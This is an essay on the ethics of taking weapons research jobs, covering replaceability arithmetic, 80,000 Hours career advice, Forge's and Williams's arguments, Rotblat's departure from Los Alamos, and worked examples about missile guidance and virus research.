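Suppose that a laboratory's second choice for a post would produce one unit of work a year, that the recruit would produce 1.1, and that the recruit's decision to apply adds 0.3 of a worker. There is then a 30 per cent chance that everything the recruit does is extra. There is a 70 per cent chance that the recruit has displaced the runner-up, in which case only the difference between them is extra. The recruit's expected effect is:

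**0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.40**

A recruit who counted everything they did would put their effect at 1.1, so replaceability removes nearly two-thirds of it. If each unit of work costs ten lives on balance, the recruit is responsible for four deaths rather than eleven, which is still harm. MacAskill's claim that Sophie makes nobody worse off depends on leaving out the 0.3. He says in a footnote that the real situation can be considerably more complex, but that this doesn't affect the basic philosophical point. The complexity does matter a great deal to a weapons researcher who wants to know whether the job does harm.

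If the runner-up's output is 1, the recruit's effect simplifies to y − (1 − a), where y is the recruit's output and a is the fraction of a worker that applying adds. The table gives the result for three kinds of recruit.

| Workers added by applying (a) | Recruit works slowly (y = 0.6) | Recruit slightly better than runner-up (y = 1.1) | Recruit much better (y = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
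| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A researcher's full advantage over the runner-up counts towards the difference they make, even where plenty of people want the job, so it matters that a job offer is evidence of ability. Employers often say that hiring is hard and that their first choice is much better than their second. But *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours article, suggests that the choice between the top candidates for investment banking jobs is probably close to random. Both could be true of different jobs. A laboratory choosing among forty new physics graduates may learn little from interviews, whereas one that needs somebody who has already designed a detonator can probably tell its candidates apart. Being more skilled than the runner-up shouldn't reassure a person who thinks the work is harmful, because a better scientist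 does more of it.

80,000 Hours has since become more dismissive of the argument. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), it judged the argument not very strong and replaceability usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This is slightly too dismissive. Few candidates could tell which row of the table applies to them, and the numbers vary by a factor of 14 between the best and worst guesses for a normally diligent recruit. But all the numbers are above zero, so a candidate who believes that the work does net harm can be confident that taking the job adds to it, without knowing how much. The amount matters only if the candidate has something to weigh against the harm, such as a plan to give away half the salary.

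### What the runner-up does instead

The analysis so far has ignored what the runner-up does next. They take another job, perhaps displacing somebody else, who displaces somebody else in turn. Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls this the Iteration Effect in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*

The chain matters most if everyone in it stays in weapons research. Suppose the 0.3 describes one laboratory and each displaced candidate applies to another like it. The first applicant adds 0.3 of a worker, the second adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, the third adds 0.147, and so on. The total approaches one, so weapons research as a whole gains a full worker even though each laboratory could have hired someone else.

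A commenter on the forum post *Apply to be a safety engineer at Lockheed Martin* describes an engineer who wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war and joins an arms company to make submarines harder to find. A submarine that can survive a first strike makes striking first less attractive. But hiring this engineer may free a colleague to work on finding submarines, which has the opposite effect, or on hypersonic missiles. The commenter wonders whether the engineer's real effect is then just the average effect of the company's work, whichever project the engineer chooses. That would be right if the company could move its engineers around freely. It's less likely for specialists, because someone who has spent fifteen years on quiet propellers can't easily switch to missile guidance.

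If the runner-up goes into civilian work, the chain looks better for the recruit, since civilian employers gain a scientist to replace the one they lost. But the exchange may be uneven. Glover points out that a scientist who cares about doing good would look for a useful project after refusing the weapons job, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work that way. A commenter on the Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, an essay criticising MacAskill, similarly argued that a hitman who loses a contract to an altruist won't take the altruist's place at a charity evaluator.

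### Taking the job to do less of it

The only negative numbers in the table are for the recruit who works slowly. A recruit who does the same work as the runner-up, at least as well, cannot reduce the harm by taking the job, however many people apply. If applying adds 0.3 of a worker, the recruit must work differently enough to do less than 70 per cent of the harm the runner-up would have done to reduce the total.

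Oskar Schindler probably passed that test. He deliberately mismanaged the munitions factories he ran for the Nazis, and spent the proceeds on saving about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill uses his case to argue that working for an evil organisation isn't always wrong. But Schindler could decide how much his factories made. A junior chemist whose output dropped by a third would probably have to explain why.

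Glover considers a scientist who tries this anyway, working just hard enough to avoid dismissal. He doubts it would go well, because the scientist would have to lie every day, might find that the habit spreads to the rest of life, and might come to feel a self-disgust that careful reasoning can't remove. Philosophers have invented simpler cases, such as Bernard Williams's chemist George, whose rival for a weapons job is much keener to do the work.

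A researcher can also make a difference by being more careful. In a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, a recruit who is half as likely as the runner-up to cause an accident lowers the risk on the same figures, since 0.5 − 0.7 is −0.2. This is the strongest argument for a conscientious person to take a dangerous job, particularly when the employer will certainly fill it, but people can easily persuade themselves that it applies to them. The Uehiro Centre essay argues that the replaceability argument has no moral limit, because anybody who considers themselves kinder than the next candidate could use it to defend dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb. The 70 per cent threshold does set some limit, but only for people who are honest about how different they would be from the next candidate.

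### People who count for more than one

An average hides large differences between researchers. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientific papers and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². If that holds exactly and nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 61 per cent of authors write only one, while the 6 per cent who write ten or more produce 45 per cent of all papers. Papers are a poor measure of influence, partly because heads of laboratories put their names on other people's work. But contributions are unlikely to be spread much more evenly in weapons research than in the rest of science.

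Established scientists therefore shouldn't reason as if they were average. But not every applicant should expect to be exceptional. The runner-up might have turned out to be exceptional too, and someone at the start of a career usually can't tell which of them it would have been.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied eminent life scientists who died while still active, and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8 per cent. A later study by Azoulay and other colleagues found that outsiders then moved into the dead scientists' fields and published more. These newcomers replaced the scientists in a sense, but they often drew on different ideas rather than continuing the same research.

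A laboratory can replace a researcher more easily than the ideas that researcher would have had. Clancy collects estimates of how often two teams make the same discovery independently, and they are lower than famous examples such as calculus and the telephone suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, only 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a project's whole life. A study of protein structures found 2.9 per cent. If the chance that someone else thinks of an abandoned idea and publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent.

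Clancy cautions that this chance may not stay constant, and that people duplicate ideas much more often when everyone can see that they will be important. The hydrogen bomb was such an idea, so no single physicist could have prevented it. An unexpected result like the one from the mousepox experiment might have gone unnoticed for decades. One researcher therefore makes more difference to accidental discoveries than to weapons that governments are already racing to build.

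Specialists can also matter more than average when a programme lacks one particular skill. Nicolaus Riehl helped the Soviet Union make uranium metal. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left a job with a Dutch contractor in the mid-1970s and took designs for uranium centrifuges home with him. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan would probably have pursued a bomb without him, but it is hard to name anyone else who would have supplied those three countries. Iraq lost a specialist in March 1990, when an assassin in Brussels shot Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer who was building Saddam Hussein an enormous gun. Nobody finished the gun, but Bull's death may not have been the only reason, because British customs officers seized parts of the barrel a few weeks later.

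Founders differ from applicants because they add jobs. If an extra applicant adds 0.3 of a worker because other people easily go elsewhere, an extra job adds 0.7, because people just as easily come from elsewhere to fill it. Someone who starts a weapons company with 50 new jobs therefore adds about 35 workers to the field, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary applicant. The figure is lower if the company wins contracts that a competitor would have had. That reduction doesn't apply to a scientist who persuades a government to fund a new kind of weapon, since the money might otherwise have gone to something unrelated.

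### Refusing together

Each scientist can be right that someone else would do the work if they refused, even if the work would not get done if all of them refused. The early 80,000 Hours article conceded that if everybody reasons this way, they may all end up doing work they would have preferred to agree not to do.

Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone refused, which is a common reply to scientists who say someone else would take the job. He credits the philosopher David Lyons with the reason. The scientist proposes to take a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that situation did the same, the result would be no worse than before. A scientist who cares about consequences therefore needs to know how many others will actually refuse.

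Suppose that a project needs ten specialists and only fifteen people in the country are qualified. The first five refusals have no effect on staffing, and each one after that leaves a post empty. One scientist's refusal therefore matters only if at least five of the other fourteen also refuse. If each of them independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least five will. This rises to 42 per cent if each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and to 91 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. The excuse that someone else would do the work is therefore very strong when the others are unlikely to refuse, but very weak when each is as likely to refuse as to accept.

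One scientist's refusal can also make others more willing to refuse. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes others readier to sell. A scientist who turns down a weapons job on principle slightly changes what colleagues think of the work, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A rival who wanted the job but didn't get it will only complain about the lack of openings. Glover admits that most scientists are too obscure to have much effect, and that nobody can predict where a spiral will start. The Manhattan Project carried on after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in 1944.

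Organised refusals have a mixed record. In April 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. West Germany never built any, but its government had already promised in 1954 not to manufacture them, so the physicists may only have made that promise harder to abandon. In the mid-1980s thousands of American scientists pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The programme still spent billions of dollars, much of it at companies and government laboratories whose staff had not signed.

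Biologists have had more success discouraging work on mirror life, where few people had the skills and some of those who did joined in warning against it. But one determined team might still make a mirror cell, whereas a weapons programme that needs hundreds of specialists slows down if half of them refuse.

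## Reasons to refuse whatever the sum

Some philosophers think a scientist could have good reason to refuse to develop a weapon even when the formula for net effect favours it. John Forge argues that supplying the means to harm people needs a justification that weapons designers can't give. Bernard Williams asked whether somebody with a deep objection to such work should set that objection aside whenever the sum favours the work.

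### A design outlasts its war

Forge (2018), in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, summarises an argument that he has also made at book length. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Weapons research produces designs for the means to harm people.
2. Harming people without justification is wrong, so providing the means to harm them needs a justification too.
3. The usual justification is that weapons defend people against aggression or deter it.
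4. Whether a weapon does that depends on who uses it, against whom, and why.
5. A design outlasts the conflict it was meant for, and its designer can't know who will use it later.
6. The usual justification therefore fails for weapons research, even if it works for some wars.

The argument begins with the primary purpose of weapons research, which Forge, in *Designed to Kill*, describes as producing the means to harm others. A steelmaker whose product ends up in tanks is not doing weapons research, because steel has plenty of other uses. Work on a nuclear deterrent does have that purpose, even if its makers hope nobody will ever fire it, because the weapon deters only if it can kill.

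Most people would also accept that supplying the means to harm needs a justification. Somebody who hands a gun to a furious neighbour shares the blame if the neighbour shoots someone. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, applies this to engineers and holds them responsible for the ways people can use their tools. The government that decides to fire the weapon is also responsible, but that doesn't excuse the engineer.

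The claim about time matters most because people can use a weapon design for as long as anyone keeps the drawings. A shipment of shells goes to a particular army in a particular war, so the supplier can ask whether that army deserves help. Mikhail Kalashnikov, a Soviet tank sergeant, took up gun design while recovering from war wounds, wanting to help his country fight off invaders. The Soviet army adopted his assault rifle in 1949. Factories around the world have since made tens of millions of them, and guerrillas, dictators' armies and child soldiers have used them in wars that had nothing to do with defending the Soviet Union. Near the end of his life, Kalashnikov wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church to ask whether he was to blame for the deaths.

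Even a small risk of misuse adds up over so many years. If a design has a 95 per cent chance of staying out of the wrong hands each decade, the chance that it does so for seven decades is 0.95^7, or about 70 per cent.

Forge's argument doesn't assume pacifism, and he accepts that defence can justify some wars. His position implies that a soldier could be right to fight with a rifle that nobody should have designed. This isn't a contradiction, just as a doctor can be right to save a patient using knowledge from an experiment that should never have taken place.

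In 2004 Forge also allowed exceptions when an engineer had a strong assurance that the results would "only be used as a just means in a just cause". Few projects come close to meeting that condition. The bouncing bomb that the British engineer Barnes Wallis designed for attacking German dams came close as far as later misuse goes, since it suited hardly any other targets and the Royal Air Force used it in a single raid, in May 1943. But the floods drowned more than a thousand people, many of them forced labourers from the Soviet Union, so it is doubtful whether the bomb was a just means.

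Forge's later position is stricter. According to Leveringhaus's review, Forge claims in his 2019 book that inventing, developing or improving weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. Calling this work inexcusable goes further than calling it impermissible, because people can have an excuse for doing what they had no right to do. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked on a Soviet bomber as a prisoner of Stalin's secret police, and it would be harsh to deny him an excuse. The claim is more plausible for scientists who could easily find other work.

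### Somebody has to design the defences

If a country is entitled to fight off an invasion, it needs weapons that work, and somebody has to design them. Forge's position would be easier to accept if every weapons researcher in the world stopped at once, because each country could then defend itself with the weapons it already had. But a scientist who resigns can't make anybody on the other side resign. If only conscientious people refuse, and they are more common or freer to refuse in countries that don't attack their neighbours, the aggressors will end up with the newer weapons.

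The philosopher Kenneth Kemp argued that scientific research for the military can even be a civic duty. One way to support this is to compare such research with jury service. People who benefit from their country's defence owe a fair share of the effort, and a physicist can contribute something that most citizens can't.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks decent people never do such work, but the duty has limits. It holds only if the government mostly uses force justly and the weapon is really needed. It wouldn't oblige anyone to work for a company that sells to whoever can pay. A physicist might also do a fair share in some other way, such as paying taxes or treating the wounded.

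A duty to one's fellow citizens doesn't remove Forge's concern about later users either. An engineer may have a duty to give the country a better missile this decade, and the same work may still arm a foreign tyrant in thirty years. Forge is right that this matters, but he puts too much weight on the designer's ignorance, since the uses a designer can't foresee include good ones, such as the Javelin's in the defence of Kyiv.

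To get from ignorance to refusal, Forge must also assume that a risk of contributing to unjust harm counts for more than an equal chance of preventing it. Many people believe something like this, for example that it is worse to poison a well than to fail to clean one, even if the same number of people fall ill. Someone who agrees will want much better evidence than a slightly favourable sum before designing a weapon. But this sets a high standard for weapons work rather than forbidding it, so the 2004 version of the argument is easier to defend than the later one.

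*Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* warns that separating public science from military work may only drive the same research into secrecy, where the public can no longer hold anyone to account. This is a sensible reason for universities to hesitate before banning such work, but a weaker reason for any one person to do it, since most employees of a secret laboratory can't do much to make it accountable.

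### Vaccines and antidotes

A blanket refusal is hardest to defend when the research is on protection. Forge denies that any weapon is inherently defensive. A country with an anti-missile system, for example, has less to fear from striking first because it can shoot down its enemy's missiles. But this argument doesn't cover vaccines, which aren't weapons.

Critics of military medicine nevertheless make a similar complaint about vaccines. Frisina sets out their case in *Medical Ethics in Military Biomedical Research*. They argue that an army whose soldiers are immune to anthrax could use it more safely as a weapon, so a vaccine programme may frighten other countries into starting weapons programmes. They add that a scientist could unknowingly contribute to offensive work, and that civilian health agencies could do any necessary research.

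Frisina, who once ran the bioethics programme at the US Army's medical research command, disagrees. In August 1995, he points out, the United Nations revealed that Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme for over four years. Iraq had loaded anthrax into at least 50 bombs and botulinum toxin into about 100 more. Disease and injuries outside battle have caused more than two-thirds of American losses in past wars, and a civilian agency might neglect diseases that mainly threaten soldiers abroad. Civilians have benefited too. During an outbreak of Rift Valley fever in Egypt in 1977 and 1978, people at high risk received a vaccine that American military researchers had developed.

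Frisina compares scientists who join this research to soldiers in a just war and those who refuse to conscientious objectors, and he thinks neither group is less ethical than the other. That seems right for vaccines, which do good without hurting anyone. Critics reasonably fear that the research will frighten rivals, but this is mainly an argument for openness, which is why Frisina relies heavily on published results and outside inspection.

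Laboratories have sometimes divided up work to protect their staff's consciences. After the Second World War, Porton Down, the British laboratory for chemical and biological weapons, gave its physicians defensive projects and its other scientists offensive ones, according to *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*. But learning how a nerve agent defeats an antidote is also useful to people making nerve agents, so the physicians may have contributed to weapons development despite this arrangement.

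### George and the keener chemist

Williams's best-known example, published in *Against Utilitarianism* in 1973, is about George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that refusing won't make the laboratory go away, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to another chemist without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

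Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the research would go more slowly. The example also avoids most of the difficulties with replaceability, because the rival will certainly fill the post if George refuses. By accepting, George adds no worker to the field, and he reduces the harm if he is even slightly less zealous than the rival.

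The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams didn't offer George's case as a counterexample to utilitarianism. He paired it with the story of Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and he thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He objected that utilitarians find these answers obvious because they leave out something that ought to affect how George and Jim think.

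Utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. On the utilitarian view, if George lets his rival have the job, he is just as responsible for the rival's extra weapons as he would be for weapons of his own. Philosophers call this negative responsibility. Williams thought it absurd to expect George to give up a conviction he has built his life around merely because another chemist's plans have changed the total. By integrity he meant something like wholeness, in which a person's actions come from their own deepest commitments. If George always did whatever produced the best total, his actions would depend on everybody's plans and would hardly be his own.

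A utilitarian might argue that George should refuse the job because he may feel so guilty in it that he does everyone more harm than good. Williams replied that if taking the job really is best, then from a utilitarian point of view the guilt is irrational and should count for little or nothing. He argued that if irrational feelings were given full weight, most people's discomfort at the sight of a small, harmless minority could become a reason to remove that minority from the country. He also didn't think George would set a bad example by taking the job, since few people would hear about his decision and most of them would already have made up their minds.

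Other consequentialists defend the conclusion. If George refuses and the keener chemist develops a deadlier gas, its victims could fairly ask why George's conscience mattered more than their lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has argued that any plausible morality will require people to set aside their commitments in an emergency, and that emergencies happen all the time. This reply is powerful when the stakes are high and the facts are as clear as in Williams's example, but real applicants can seldom be sure who the runner-up is, let alone how zealous that person would be.

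A commitment also has consequences. If George keeps his opposition to chemical weapons, it may affect how he votes, what he campaigns for and what he tells his students for the next forty years. If taking the job would destroy that opposition, the calculation should include those effects, and refusing may have the better outcome more often than the story suggests. Williams thought, however, that someone who weighs a deep conviction as just one more consequence has already lost the argument about integrity.

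People can act with integrity whether or not their commitments are worth having. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, was a fervent patriot, and that work came from convictions as deep as George's. Williams's case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Forge's argument does. It gives a reason to refuse only to applicants who abhor weapons work, though that reason holds even if the sum somewhat favours accepting.

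### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat had to make a similar decision in real life, though he made it after taking the job. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in Warsaw in early 1939 when he realised that a fission bomb might be possible, and he moved to Liverpool that April. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he agonised for months. On a visit to Poland that August, he showed his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no mistake in them and refused to advise him, but said he would not do the work himself. After Germany overran Poland, where Rotblat's wife had stayed because she was too ill to travel, he proposed the research to his head of department, James Chadwick.

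In a passage from his 1985 article, reproduced in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), Rotblat writes that he wanted the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and never imagined that his own side would drop it, even on the Germans. He later decided that this reasoning was mistaken. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) records his conclusion that Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences.

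Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. That March, General Groves said over dinner at the Chadwicks' that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat was stunned. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race after the war. In October, by Rotblat's account, Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

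Some of this account needs caution because Rotblat gave it four decades later. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of it. His biographer, Brown, in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's published version, though no less noble. His wife's fate may well have influenced him too. But nobody disputes that he left while the work was still going on, and Holdren, in *Retrospective*, says he was the only scientist to do so on moral grounds.

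Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account* gives the reasons he heard for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to oppose its use once peace came. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists there had no moral scruples about the work and were happy to let others decide how to use it.

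Of the reasons to carry on, only the argument about Japan deserves much weight. It was an argument about consequences, made during a terrible war, and historians still disagree about whether the bomb was needed to end it. But these scientists had not joined for that reason. Within a few years, before anyone had tested the weapon, its intended target had changed from Germany to Japan, and at least one of the people in charge was already thinking about the Soviet Union. This strongly supports Forge's claim that designers can't control what happens to their work. Rotblat had about as good a purpose as anyone could when he joined, and he still had no assurance about how the bomb would be used.

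Williams would have accepted Rotblat's decision to leave Los Alamos more readily than a strict utilitarian, who would first ask what difference his leaving made. Rotblat's own project was to prevent a Nazi victory. Once Germany no longer had a bomb programme, staying would have meant adopting other people's projects as his own.

Rotblat's departure made very little difference to the bomb, and the project tested its first device seven months after he sailed. He couldn't persuade anyone to follow him, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He could easily disprove its details, and the intelligence chief admitted that it was worthless but still insisted on silence. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because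 he was worried about his wife. A refusal can't set off the kind of spiral that Glover described if nobody hears about it.

Rotblat also did not give up nuclear physics at once. Brown reports that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in having him back, and wanted him to collate the nuclear data that scientists were bringing home from America. Rotblat also helped to plan a large new accelerator in Liverpool. He resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics only after the United States bombed Japan in August 1945. He took up a post at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London in 1950, when Britain was already developing its own bomb.

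His later work against nuclear weapons is easier to credit. He discussed a halt to nuclear weapons research with colleagues in Liverpool, who seem to have liked the idea. He used a Japanese scientist's analysis of fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test to work out that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, and published this despite official opposition. He signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war in 1955 and took a leading part in the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

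It is hard to say how much of this depended on his having left. Manhattan Project veterans who had stayed to the end also joined Pugwash, and his expertise on bombs came partly from having worked on one. His resignation probably gave him a moral authority they lacked. But he didn't conclude that a scientist must always refuse. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

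### Harm that researchers foresee but don't intend

Civilian researchers whose findings could be used to do harm are in a different position from Rotblat at Los Alamos. Many people think it is worse to intend harm than to foresee it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, makes this more precise. An act with a harmful side effect can be permissible if it isn't wrong in itself, the person intends the harm neither as an end nor as a means, and the good it does is important enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, the doctrine can permit a pilot to bomb an arms factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, but not to bomb homes to terrify the population.

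A rough way to tell intended from foreseen harm is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm couldn't happen. The Australian mousepox team could still have worked on controlling mice if nobody could ever use their result against people. A missile that couldn't hurt anyone would be useless. The ferret experiments are a harder case because the researchers deliberately made a dangerous virus easier to spread, though they didn't need anybody to fall ill.

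This difference is a good reason not to extend a blanket objection from weapons work to all of biology, but it separates the two kinds of work less than it might seem to. Kalashnikov intended his rifle to kill invaders. Most of the killings it made possible were a side effect that he didn't intend, though he could perhaps have foreseen it. If Forge may count those deaths against a weapons designer, he must also count the possible victims of a published viral sequence against a biologist. Like a weapon's design, the sequence lasts indefinitely, and the biologist has no more control than the designer over who uses it.

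Consequentialists go further and treat intended and foreseen harm alike, so for them the biologist's good intentions matter only if they change what happens. Even Williams was not very impressed by the traditional distinction. But people who accept double effect also have to weigh the consequences, because the doctrine requires the good to be important enough to justify the harm. A civilian scientist therefore still has to estimate benefits, misuse and the chance of catastrophe, but has rather more freedom than a weapons designer to act on a favourable answer.

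According to Douglas, any scientist who reasonably seems to face a dual-use problem has to deal with it. They can assess the likely uses of the knowledge and decide whether to proceed, or they can try to escape the problem, for instance by preventing the misuse without losing the benefits.

Rotblat's own solution was to change fields. The bomb had convinced him that even pure research is soon applied, so he chose a field where he expected the applications to be good. At St Bartholomew's he supervised the physician Patricia Lindop's study of how radiation affects mice of different ages, which eventually involved a colony of 30,000 animals. Findings about lethal doses could in principle interest people planning a nuclear war as well as those trying to protect patients. But war planners could already study the casualties of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it would be strange to give up medical research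 just to keep a few more figures from them.

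## How career advisers treat harmful jobs

In June 2017, two years after its list of harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours published its main advice on whether to take such jobs, and it still had that advice on its website in 2026. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. It also tells people in any job to avoid actions that seem very wrong by ordinary standards, such as committing fraud to raise money for charity.

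This advice doesn't forbid all harm, because every career causes some. 80,000 Hours points out that even vegans eat grain, and harvesting it kills field mice. The advice therefore focuses on how much harm a job does and in what way.

### Why the usual answer is no

80,000 Hours gives five reasons for advising against harmful jobs by default. A harmful job may violate people's rights. It may do harm that the applicant hasn't counted. The applicant has probably overestimated the benefits, and may also be mistaken about ethics. Finally, there is often a similar job that does no serious harm.

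The hidden harms include damage to the worker's reputation and to any movement they belong to. People who do work they think is wrong may lose motivation or become less honest. They also make such jobs look more acceptable to others, who probably won't use the jobs to do good. 80,000 Hours adds that harmful industries often shrink, leaving their workers with less useful skills. This last point is weak for weapons research because governments have been buying more weapons since 2022.

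People overestimate a job's benefits partly for a statistical reason. If someone compares twenty jobs using rough estimates, the job that looks best is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Wishful thinking makes this worse, particularly when the job also offers money or status.

80,000 Hours cites a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. An applicant who cares only about outcomes should therefore allow for the possibility that that view is mistaken. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't always favour refusing the job. If Kenneth Kemp is right that military research can be a civic duty, turning it down might be wrong too.

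The availability of alternatives is the most useful of the five reasons, because an applicant can check it without estimating how many deaths the work would cause. An engineer who can design missile guidance systems can often find similar work on airliners or satellites. This reason is less useful for someone who has spent fifteen years on a speciality that only armed forces need.

### The step-by-step test

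80,000 Hours accepts that there are exceptions, and offers a test for finding them:

1. If the harms, including the hidden ones, are larger than the benefits, refuse the job.
2. If the counterfactual benefits are about 100 times the harms, and the applicant is highly confident of this, they plausibly outweigh the moral objections. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and people with stricter views might want more than 1,000.
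3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, ask whether the job harms people as a means to an end, whether those people have not consented, whether it exploits one group, and whether it is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

The article also suggests that a much lower ratio, perhaps two to five, can be enough when the harm is only a side effect.

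80,000 Hours weighs the good and harm done by someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and donates $50,000, enough by its figures to save about seven lives. It considers this donation as good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and puts the harm done by an average finance worker at about $70,000. The good is about 57 times the harm, below the threshold of 100, so whether the job is acceptable depends on how the person makes the money. 80,000 Hours accepts winning it from wealthy investors who understand the risks, but not hiding the risks of a mortgage from the borrower.

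The charity doesn't show a similar calculation for "weapons development", which is on its admittedly rough list of ten jobs that are probably too harmful even for someone who donates. Being on the list is weak evidence against a job, because the list also includes fundraising for a charity that is less effective than average. If a few charities are far better than the rest, most charities are below average, and most professional fundraisers would have a job on the list.

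### A missile-guidance engineer

Ruth, an invented engineer, has an offer to improve the guidance of an air-launched missile. She hopes that it will kill fewer bystanders. Suppose that the new guidance cuts civilian deaths per strike by a fraction r, and that commanders respond by increasing the number of strikes by a fraction s. The benefit is the deaths avoided in strikes that would have happened anyway, and the harm is the deaths in the additional strikes:

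**Benefits ÷ harms = r / (s × (1 − r))**

| Increase in strikes (s) | Ratio if deaths per strike fall by 20% | Ratio if deaths per strike fall by 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 100 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 5 | 60 |
| 25% | 1 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6 |

With a 20 per cent improvement, the benefits are at least 100 times the harms only if the number of strikes rises by no more than 0.25 per cent. With a 75 per cent improvement, the number of strikes can rise by up to 3 per cent. Nobody can forecast a future war that precisely. The formula also leaves out rivals who copy the guidance and any attacks the missile deters. Ruth can't be highly confident of a ratio of 100, so she has to answer the moral questions.

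Taken literally, they count against her. A missile protects some people by killing or threatening others, who haven't agreed to it. But many philosophers think that soldiers who take part in an unjust invasion lose their right not to be attacked, and 80,000 Hours accepts that civilian casualties can be tolerable in a just war if the army tries to avoid them. If Ruth agrees, and expects her country to fight only just wars, the remaining harm is a side effect and a ratio of five might be enough. But if the manufacturer plans to sell the missile to a government that bombs its own towns, the job probably fails at the first step.

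Ruth might also try to clear the threshold by donating. Suppose that 500 strikes a year kill 250 civilians, and that the new guidance prevents 50 of these deaths but leads to 25 extra strikes that kill ten people. If she joins a team of 200 and adds 0.4 of an average worker, like the recruit in the earlier example, her share of those ten deaths is 0.02 a year. A $50,000 donation that saves seven lives would prevent 350 times as many deaths. On these figures she would clear the threshold easily, even though 80,000 Hours doubts that donations can make up for weapons development.

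Counting only counterfactual benefits closes most of this loophole. If Ruth could earn the same salary designing autopilots for airliners, she could make the same donation from that job, so the donation wouldn't count in the weapons job's favor. Only any extra money the weapons job allowed her to give would count.

### A biologist who studies how a virus spreads

Daniel, who is also invented, wants to know how a virus passes between people. If he works from samples that hospitals send him, he creates nothing dangerous and hardly needs the test. His job is harder to judge if he alters the virus to find out what would make it spread more easily.

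The figures from the ferret dispute can also be applied to Daniel's job. If his laboratory's work cut the yearly chance of a natural pandemic by 1%, the benefits would be between a third of the harms and about three times the harms on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the accident risk. On Fouchier's, the benefits would be about 11 million times the harms. Daniel's job could therefore fail at the first step or pass at the second, depending on which virologists and epidemiologists he believes.

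The requirement for high confidence helps here. If Daniel thinks there is one chance in ten that Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, 0.1 per cent a year, is right, and that the risk is otherwise negligible, the risk averages 0.01 per cent a year and the ratio is only about three. To reach 100, he would have to put that chance below one in 300, which would be hard to justify after the safety lapses at the CDC. The benefit is also a guess, since critics of the ferret work found no evidence that it led to better decisions.

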